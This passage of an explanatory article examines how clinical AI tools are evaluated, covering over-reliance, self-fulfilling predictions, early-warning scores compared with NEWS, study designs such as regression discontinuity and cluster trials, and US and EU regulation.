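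Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. They should have exposed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Explanations may also add little when a model's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when explanations were added.

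Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, also from 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital would probably notice a product that was wrong 30% of the time. A more accurate product would mislead doctors less often, but it might also give them less reason to check, so they could miss a larger share of its errors.

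*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from 2026, notes that language models may help doctors more when they come with training in how to use AI. Training is not enough to stop over-reliance, however. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

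A model's apparent confidence is little help in spotting such mistakes. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. Confidence averaged 95% for correct answers and 88% for wrong answers that could have seriously harmed a patient. Greater accuracy did not always mean greater safety. Replacing a simple search of a radiology reference site with a multi-step one raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but the share of answers that were confident and dangerously wrong also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%.

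Most of these experiments used invented or simulated advice, and over-reliance may be weaker in real clinics. Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists' notes differed when their patients had first talked to a chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so there was no sign that the specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments or that the chatbot had improved their decisions.

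### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

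In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with the slow-growing tumours but doubles it with the fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 (not treated) |
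| Deaths | 80 | 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUROC improves. It ranks patients better because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

Calibration would reveal the change at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But if the hospital refits the model to the new data, the model will predict 20% and appear well calibrated and more accurate than before. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example, in which a model leads doctors to withhold artificial lung support from stem-cell transplant patients. Their survival worsens, and nobody finds out if the technology later improves enough to help them.

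Even a correct prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether treatment would have helped. If they stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, and the patient would have died anyway, the model has done no harm in that case. But the death looks the same as one that treatment could have prevented. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that this obstacle to learning is the core problem, whether or not the prediction changed the outcome.

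Conversely, a model's AUROC can fall because the model helps patients. Suppose a sepsis model places 100 patients in a high-risk group, where 40 would die without its alerts, and 100 in a low-risk group, where 10 would die. Its AUROC is 0.70. The alerts then lead to treatment that saves 20 of the 40. The AUROC falls to 0.60 because the two groups now have more similar death rates. A hospital that judged its models by AUROC alone would switch off this useful model while keeping the harmful cancer model.

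van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's outcome. The reasoning is short. If the predictions matched outcomes under the old treatment policy and also match them under the new one, the outcomes must be the same. Either treatment stayed the same for each group, or the change in treatment had no effect. Their proof covers a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Real hospitals are messier, but the warning about monitoring still applies. Most sepsis and deterioration alerts lead to more treatment for high-risk patients, so for them the likelier mistake is to discard a model that helps.

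### Learned early-warning scores compared with NEWS

A more accurate model may also add little because a simple score already finds most of the same patients. *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared ways of predicting death within 24 hours, using more than two million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals from 2018 to 2023. The researchers weighted the data to account for treatment during patients' stays, which could otherwise have hidden how ill they were. NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, had an AUROC of 0.902. A learned model that added blood results, age, sex and medical history reached 0.932.

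They then compared the scores by net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts. At the most favourable threshold, the learned model correctly identified 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS. The figure is 1.9 in the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, according to *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026).

If the shares from the earlier example also applied to those 1.9 patients, staff would not have already recognized half of them, would act on half of the alerts for that half, and would prevent a quarter of the deaths among the patients they acted on. The learned model would then save one more life than NEWS for about every 84,000 patients.

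The gain was much larger among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, at 78.1 additional correct identifications per 10,000. On the same assumptions, that would save one more life for about every 2,000 such patients. But staff are already supposed to respond urgently to a score that high, so they would probably have recognized more than half of these patients without the model. The learned model might still help by showing which of several very ill patients needs attention first.

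The Danish researchers also tested a shorter NEWS without blood pressure and temperature. They estimate that omitting these measurements would save about three minutes per patient encounter. The shorter score made 0.1 fewer correct identifications per 10,000 among patients with a full NEWS of 4 or less, but 60.2 fewer among those with 7 or more. Because the full score requires blood pressure and temperature, a hospital would have to rely on an earlier full reading to decide who could safely have the shorter check.

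Some learned scores don't even beat NEWS on accuracy. Edelson, Krumholz and Rhodes (2024) compared three commercial AI scores with three simple ones at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. Of the AI scores, only eCART predicted deterioration better than NEWS, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Epic's widely available Deterioration Index was among the worst of the six.

NEWS is also a modest standard to beat. Shah (2021) wrote that NEWS, qSOFA and similar scores had not reliably improved care or patient outcomes. SCREEN has since provided some evidence for qSOFA, but a hospital that replaces NEWS with a slightly more accurate model still has to find out whether either helps its patients.

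## Study designs between offline accuracy and patient outcomes

Researchers can test a model on stored records in a few weeks, while a trial that counts deaths may take years. Several study designs fall between these two. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest evidence about patients, though a careful study of one design can be more convincing than a careless study of the next.

| Design | Question | Main weakness |
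|---|---|---|
| External validation | Does the model still predict well for other patients? | Nobody's care changes |
| Decision-curve analysis | Would acting on the predictions do more good than harm? | It assumes that staff act and that acting helps |
| Silent trial | Does the software work on live data, and how many alerts would it send? | Nobody responds to the alerts |
| Simulated cases | Does the advice change clinicians' decisions? | Written cases are tidier than patients |
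| Before-and-after study | Did outcomes change when the system arrived? | Other things changed too |
| Comparison around an alert threshold | Did the alert help patients who only just triggered it? | The answer covers only those patients |
| Rapid repeated randomization | Which version of an alert works better here? | Rare or late outcomes are out of reach |
| Randomization by patient | Did the alert cause the difference? | The same clinicians treat both groups |
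| Randomization by cluster | Did giving the system to whole wards or hospitals cause the difference? | There are few clusters, and patients move between them |

### Stored data and net benefit

CONCERN is an early-warning system that estimates hospital patients' risk from how nurses keep records, because a worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* that, before the trial, they trained the model at one American health system, where its AUROC averaged about 0.95, and then validated it externally at another.

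CONCERN was trained to predict events that included rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care. Staff decide on both, so its predictions, like the Epic Sepsis Model's, may partly repeat what staff already suspect. This is more its purpose than a defect, because it is meant to show the nurse's concern to the rest of the team. But external validation can't show whether passing on that concern helps anyone.

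Decision-curve analysis uses the same stored data to ask whether acting on a model's predictions would be worthwhile. It extends the net-benefit calculation for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to any threshold probability $p_t$, the risk at which a clinician would be equally willing to act or not. For $n$ patients:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

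For example, a system might monitor 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the condition, and send 24 true alerts and 97 false ones. A ward that would examine up to ten patients to find one true case has a threshold of 10%, so each false alert cancels one ninth of the benefit of a true one. The system's net benefit is 0.024 − 0.097/9, or about 0.013, which is equivalent to finding 13 patients with no false alerts. Examining all 1,000 patients has a net benefit of −0.078, and examining none has a net benefit of 0.

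A busier ward might be willing to examine at most four patients to find one true case, which is a threshold of 25%. At that threshold, the same alerts score −0.008, and the ward would be better off without them. The break-even threshold is 19.8%, the same as the system's PPV. The two are always equal for a fixed set of alerts, because alerts are better than no system only when the proportion that are correct exceeds the threshold.

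A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The Danish comparison of NEWS with a learned model used this method. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) say in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that the method is most useful when an output leads directly to a clinical action. It is much less informative about an alert that most doctors dismiss.

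### Silent trials and simulated cases

A silent trial can reveal problems that don't appear in stored data, such as blood results that reach the software an hour late. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built a model that predicts deterioration within 12 hours on wards for patients who need closer monitoring than usual. It checked the model's output on current patients through 2024, and the system went live in May 2025. The software now collects new data every 20 minutes and pages staff if a patient's risk is above a threshold. It then mutes further pages about that patient for six hours. A silent trial can count the pages such a rule would send, but it can't show how many of them staff would answer.

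Hospitals can also run a silent system beside a live one, creating alerts for some patients without sending them to staff. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four wards in New York that compared such patients with others whose alerts did go to staff. Both groups came from the same months, but the study did not assign them at random, so the patients or the staff may have differed from the start.

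Studies that use simulated cases involve clinicians and are quick to randomize. Researchers can also test things that would be unethical on a ward, such as showing doctors deliberately biased predictions, as Jabbour and colleagues did. But the samples are often small. Taj and colleagues count 244 completed cases from 50 participants in the trial by Goh and colleagues, which gave physicians a language model. The middle half of the scores ran from 66% to 87% with the model and from 63% to 84% without it. With that much variation between cases, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

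### A before-and-after study of automatic rapid-response calls

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected Epic's Deterioration Index directly to its rapid response teams, which bring intensive care expertise to patients on ordinary wards. Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in July 2026.

The index uses 31 items from the patient's record and updates every 15 minutes, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. When a score passed 60, the software sent a message to the rapid response team's phones, so nobody on the ward had to notice the score first. Predefined rules blocked the message if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

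Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk and 24% lower without it, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from measured differences between the earlier and later patients. The patients may also have differed in ways that were not measured.

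The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. An 18% reduction in odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, preventing one death for every three or four additional rapid response calls. Few hospital interventions work that well. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from combining early-warning scores with rapid response teams.

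The definition of "high-risk" could account for some of the difference. The index uses nursing assessments and vital signs, so if nurses checked patients more closely once the system was live, more patients with brief, harmless changes could have scored above 60. Including them would lower the group's death rate, as extra mild cases may have done in the COMPOSER study. The bias could also go the other way if staff started treating patients at a score of 50, because some would then never have reached 60, and the remaining high-risk group would have been sicker.

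Pennic treats the study as proof that the alerts cut mortality. The researchers more reasonably credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages, but they still assume that something in the programme caused the fall in mortality.

An interrupted time series addresses one weakness of this design by using the trend before the change as well as the average. Suppose a hospital's quarterly mortality is 10.0%, 9.8%, 9.6% and 9.4% before it installs a system, and 9.2%, 9.0%, 8.8% and 8.6% afterwards. The average fell from 9.7% to 8.9%, but mortality was already falling by 0.2 percentage points a quarter and continued at the same rate, so an interrupted time series would estimate the system's effect as zero. It still could not separate the system's effect from that of another change made in the same month, such as hiring more nurses.

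### Patients just above and below the threshold

Stanford University Hospital used the same Epic index with an alert threshold of 65. A patient who scores 66 is barely sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first sets off the alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is a likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, published in 2024, compared patients with scores just above and just below an alert threshold in four general medical units. An alert prompted the patient's nurse and physician to discuss the case together. The study covered 9,938 patients from January 2021 to November 2022, according to The Hospitalist, but the main analysis used only the 963 whose scores were close to the threshold. The combined rate of rapid response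 calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was about 10 percentage points lower just above the threshold than the trend below it predicted. The plausible range was wide, from 1 to 20 points.

This is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison because both groups were in the same units during the same period. It would fail if something else also changed at a score of 65, such as a hospital policy that used the same threshold. It also doesn't measure the effect of an alert for a patient who scores 90, whose nurse probably doesn't need one.

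The Stanford study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome that earlier attention might prevent. In the New Jersey study, the calls were the treatment, so an increase meant that the system was working. Either choice can be sensible, but the number of calls is hard to interpret on its own, because fewer calls could mean that patients stayed well or that staff missed their decline.

### Repeated randomization inside one hospital

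NYU Langone Health in New York set up a programme to test its everyday procedures with short randomized trials, and reported in 2019 that it had completed ten in the first year. In one, changing the wording of a prompt led clinicians to prescribe more medication to help patients stop smoking. In several others, the hospital's routine practices made no difference.

Comparing versions of an alert is inexpensive in an electronic health record (EHR). The software can show one version to patients with even record numbers and another to those with odd ones, then record the results for each group. The hospital keeps the better version and tests the next change against it. Leisman and colleagues studied sepsis reminders that switched weekly, a related approach that compares time periods instead of groups of patients.

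Such tests suit outcomes that are common and appear quickly, such as whether a doctor orders a medical test. They are less useful for measuring deaths. If a hospital tests ten useless changes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work, so the hospital should repeat a surprising result before relying on it.

### Randomizing patients: alerts from heart tracings

Researchers in Taiwan tested a model that uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate patients' risk of dying. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients, treated by 39 physicians at two hospitals, to two groups. For half of the patients, the physician received the model's report, with a warning if the risk was high.

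*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group died within 90 days, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients in the alert group. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the result only just reached statistical significance.

Almost all the benefit was in patients whose tracings the model had rated high-risk, with a hazard ratio of 0.69. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. Patients in that group also received more intensive care when their doctors saw the alert. In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Lin, one of the researchers, says the patients who gained most were those without obvious signs of illness. Doctors would have given clearly critical patients intensive care anyway.

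The causes of death are harder to explain. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of those with alerts and 2.4% of those without died of heart disease, a hazard ratio of 0.07, which is far too low to take literally. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol puts the total reduction in this group at 7 deaths per 100 patients, so about two thirds of the avoided deaths were not cardiac. Closer monitoring could plausibly prevent deaths from other causes, but the researchers say they do not fully understand how the alert reduced mortality.

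The same 39 physicians treated both groups, so the alerts could also have affected the care of comparison patients. If physicians began examining every tracing more closely because of the alerts, comparison patients benefited too and the trial understates the effect. The trial overstates the effect if physicians gave flagged patients time or intensive care beds that comparison patients would otherwise have had.

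Hsieh, Lin and colleagues estimate in *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* that the alerts cost $59,500 per death averted. The plausible range is wide, from a small saving to about $386,000, mostly because the number of deaths averted is so uncertain.

A later trial of ECG alerts found no such benefit. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) tested alerts about a weakly pumping heart in hospital patients. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients with the alerts and 17.3% without them. In the same groups, 4.3% and 4.5% of patients died (hazard ratio 1.00, plausible range 0.84 to 1.17). The two trials don't conflict, because the second alert was about a different problem and evidently did not change what doctors ordered. Together they show that an ECG alert needs its own evidence,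 even when it resembles one that worked.

### MASAI and three successive outcomes

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomly assigned individual women to standard or AI-supported screening. Its successive reports covered outcomes more directly related to the women's health. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who decided which women to call back.

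| Report | Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet Oncology*, 2023 | Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025 | Cancers found at screening | 338 of 53,043 women | 262 of 52,872 women |
| *The Lancet*, 2026 | Cancers appearing between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

In the first report, on about 80,000 women, AI cut workload by 44% with no loss of detection. That helps a health service short of radiologists but does not directly benefit patients. In the second report, which covered all the women in the trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers. The extra detection could help or harm patients, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating those only does harm.

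Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are a better test. They include tumours that the radiologists missed and others that grew quickly afterwards, and they tend to be more dangerous. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to consider AI-supported reading acceptable if the results ruled out a rate more than 20% higher. The results met that criterion but did not show that AI-supported reading was better.

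In the last two rows of the table, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would therefore have been found at the next screening round or never noticed. If the software mainly found cancers early, the next round should find fewer in the AI group. If it doesn't, overdiagnosis becomes the likelier explanation. Neither result would show the effect on deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years and probably many more women to measure.

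### Randomizing wards: the CONCERN trial

CONCERN displays a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The whole team is meant to share this information, so showing the icon for only half of the patients on a ward would be awkward. Rossetti and colleagues therefore randomized wards and intensive care units, assigning 37 units to show the icon and 37 to usual care at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Each health system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) is the journal version.

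| Outcome | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% on units with the icon and 0.95% on the others, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. The average stay was also shorter on units with the icon, at 158 hours compared with 173, a reduction of 8.6%. The preprint reports 11.2%, which does not match its own figures. Liu, a physician who summarized the trial for other doctors, concluded that the intervention works and saves lives.

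A 36% reduction in deaths is very large for an icon that interrupts nobody and requires no response. The increase in transfers to intensive care could plausibly explain it, since doctors may have moved patients there early enough to save them. But several features of the trial could have exaggerated the benefit.

One possible explanation for the icon group's lower death rate is how the researchers counted deaths. They followed each patient only until the first bad event, so if a patient went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later, the analysis recorded a transfer and no death. More patients in the icon group had such transfers, so more of that group's deaths could have gone uncounted. This can't be the whole explanation. At the usual-care rate, the icon group would have had about 133 more deaths than it did, but it had only about 60 to 100 extra transfers, depending on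 the adjustment, and most of those patients would have survived.

The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the counted events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the icon group. By chance, the usual-care group also had 12 intensive care units, compared with 9 in the icon group. The analysis adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, but with so few units, a single unit with unusually sick patients can affect the result.

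The researchers had planned to analyse whole units, but patients often moved between units with and without the icon. The researchers therefore analysed individual patients instead, and attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. This solution is practical, but it partly gives up the benefit of randomization, because staff choose where to send patients according to how ill they are.

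A smaller trial in Virginia shows how moving patients between trial groups can undermine the results. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark tested a screen showing each patient's risk over time on an 85-bed heart ward, with 10,422 visits randomized in clusters. Nobody had to respond to the display, and patients did no better with it. But clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds that had the display, often moving sicker patients towards it, apparently because they valued it. The analysis stopped following these patients when they moved.

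The CONCERN trial is still good evidence that the system helped, and much stronger evidence than the New Jersey study. But the true reduction in deaths is probably well below 36%.

### Choosing whom to randomize and what to count

Randomizing patients gives the most information per patient, and it works when advice about one person is unlikely to change the care of the next. A risk estimate from a particular heart tracing mostly meets that condition, but clinicians can apply general advice about antibiotics to other patients, which is why the Kenyan trial randomized clinical officers instead. A system that changes how a ward communicates should be randomized by ward, and one that comes with hospital-wide training should be randomized by hospital, as in the Chinese stroke trial. Larger units reduce the spread of the intervention into the comparison group, but there are fewer of them, so chance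 differences matter more. A reasonable rule is to pick the smallest unit that keeps the two groups separate and to check, before the trial begins, how often patients move between units.

The main outcome should be something the alert cannot change just by appearing. An alert that tells staff to call a rapid response team will raise the number of calls, and one that prompts blood cultures will raise the number of sepsis diagnoses. Comparing deaths among everyone assigned to each group avoids this problem. If deaths are too rare, researchers can use an earlier outcome that other trials have already shown helps patients when it is changed.

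Leaving people out of the analysis after randomization can make a programme look beneficial when it isn't. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial in which a model selected people for atrial fibrillation tests. Doctors diagnosed it or a related arrhythmia in 5.6% of all the high-risk people invited, compared with 4.9% under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who actually had the tests, the figure was 9.4%. But people who accept an invitation to be tested may already have symptoms, so the fair comparison with usual care uses the 5.6% among everyone invited.

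### When the model changes during a trial

Software changes faster than drugs do. McKinney and colleagues suggest fixing the model's version for an evaluation, so that it is clear which version the results apply to. But that version may no longer be in use by the time the trial ends. In Kenya, stronger language models were available before the trial finished.

A randomized comparison remains valid after the system is updated, because both groups are still running at the same time, but it then measures the average effect of the versions used. Suppose version 1 cuts deaths by 10% for six months and version 2, installed halfway through the trial, has no effect. With equal numbers of patients in each half, the trial will show a reduction of about 5%, which is not the effect of either version. Comparing the two halves won't establish which version was better, because the patients and the season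 also changed. The hospital would have to randomize again between the old version and the new one.

A sensible plan lists in advance which changes the team may make and requires the team to record the date of each. Correcting a broken data feed is different from refitting the model or moving the threshold. If the hospital expects to keep updating the software after the trial, the plan can instead define the treatment as the whole service, including updates. The result then applies to the system as that team maintains it and may not transfer to a hospital that installs it and never updates it. US regulators similarly let device manufacturers get advance approval for a defined set of future changes and the tests each must pass.

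### What the reporting standards cover

Three checklists correspond to different stages of this work:

- **TRIPOD+AI** (2024) covers studies that develop or validate a prediction model, whether it uses ordinary regression or machine learning. It asks for the source of the data, the handling of missing values, and calibration as well as AUROC.
- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) covers the first small-scale use with real patients and clinicians. It adds questions about how people used the system, what went wrong, and how both the software and its users changed along the way.
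- **CONSORT-AI** (2020) covers reports of randomized trials. It asks for the version of the software, how staff obtained and entered the data, how clinicians used the output, and an analysis of errors.

McKinney and colleagues also recommend TRIPOD-LLM, a related checklist for language models. Compliance with reporting checklists has been poor. Rossetti and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 41 randomized trials of machine learning in health care, none of which followed every item in CONSORT-AI.

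These standards cover what researchers should disclose and do not set a minimum quality of evidence. The CONCERN report follows CONSORT and its extensions for AI, cluster trials and trials in routine care. Its method of counting deaths is still open to criticism, but the report describes the method, so readers can evaluate it.

### What regulators require

Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires a decision-support system to improve patient outcomes in a randomized trial before hospitals use it.

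Software that meets the exclusion conditions in the FDA's January 2026 guidance is not a device, so its maker does not have to submit any evidence to the FDA. The agency also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided that it meets the other conditions. A sepsis alarm that requires an immediate response would probably not qualify, because the clinician has little time to review its basis. Makers of software that does count as a device usually bring it to market by showing that it is about as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale, and accuracy studies are often enough to show this.

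EU law covers more software. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a program that checks prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa, or a higher class if an error could cause serious harm or death. All these classes require review by an independent body. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date with data from real use. Official guidance divides the evaluation into three parts: a sound link between the output and the patient's condition, reliable processing of the data, and clinically relevant results in the intended patients. For many products, manufacturers can use stored data to show clinically relevant results. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for such devices on risk management, data quality,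 record-keeping and human oversight, but does not require an outcome trial.

### How much evidence to demand before use

That leaves the decision largely to hospitals, and specialists disagree about what they should ask for.

The argument for randomized evidence on patient outcomes is that weaker evidence has misled people before. The kidney-injury rule was almost always right and experts assumed its alert was harmless, but more patients died at two of the hospitals that used it. Topol noted that most of 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI measured intermediate results, such as finding a polyp, and that none had reducing deaths as its main aim. The ECG trial in Taiwan then showed that a trial with that aim was feasible.

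The trial was feasible partly because about one patient in 25 died within 90 days. In Kenyan primary care, a trial of admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients, and the software would be obsolete by the time the trial finished. Strictly requiring outcome trials would also favour older practices that never passed the same test. According to the Korean study, American guidelines still recommend early-warning systems on ordinary wards despite the disappointing Cochrane review. A hospital that adopted NEWS without outcome trials should explain why it requires them for a replacement.

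People on the other side would accept evidence of better care processes, a check on local patients and continuous monitoring. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that repeated local validation should replace one-off external validation, because a model's accuracy depends on the hospital and the year. This argument is persuasive about accuracy, and a hospital in New Jersey can't learn from a trial in Taiwan whether its own data feed works. But monitoring accuracy doesn't show whether a system helps patients, since a model can lower its own AUROC by saving lives or raise it by harming people. Process outcomes can also mislead. In Kenya, the officers' notes improved much more than their prescribing did.

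Much of the disagreement depends on whether studies have already shown that the action an alert prompts works. Anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, so if an alert gets more of the right patients onto them, without more bleeding than expected, a hospital doesn't need to count strokes to prove the benefit again. A general warning that a patient "may deteriorate" isn't tied to a proven treatment in this way. A hospital should want evidence on outcomes for that kind of alert, or at least introduce it in a way that produces some.

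Randomized evidence is often easier to produce than either side implies. RWJBarnabas piloted its alerts at one hospital in May 2023 and tried them at three more later that year before extending them to the rest, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Because it was already introducing the system in stages, as Intermountain did with its pneumonia tool, choosing the order of the remaining hospitals at random would have turned the rollout into a small stepped-wedge trial with the same software and training and almost the same timetable.
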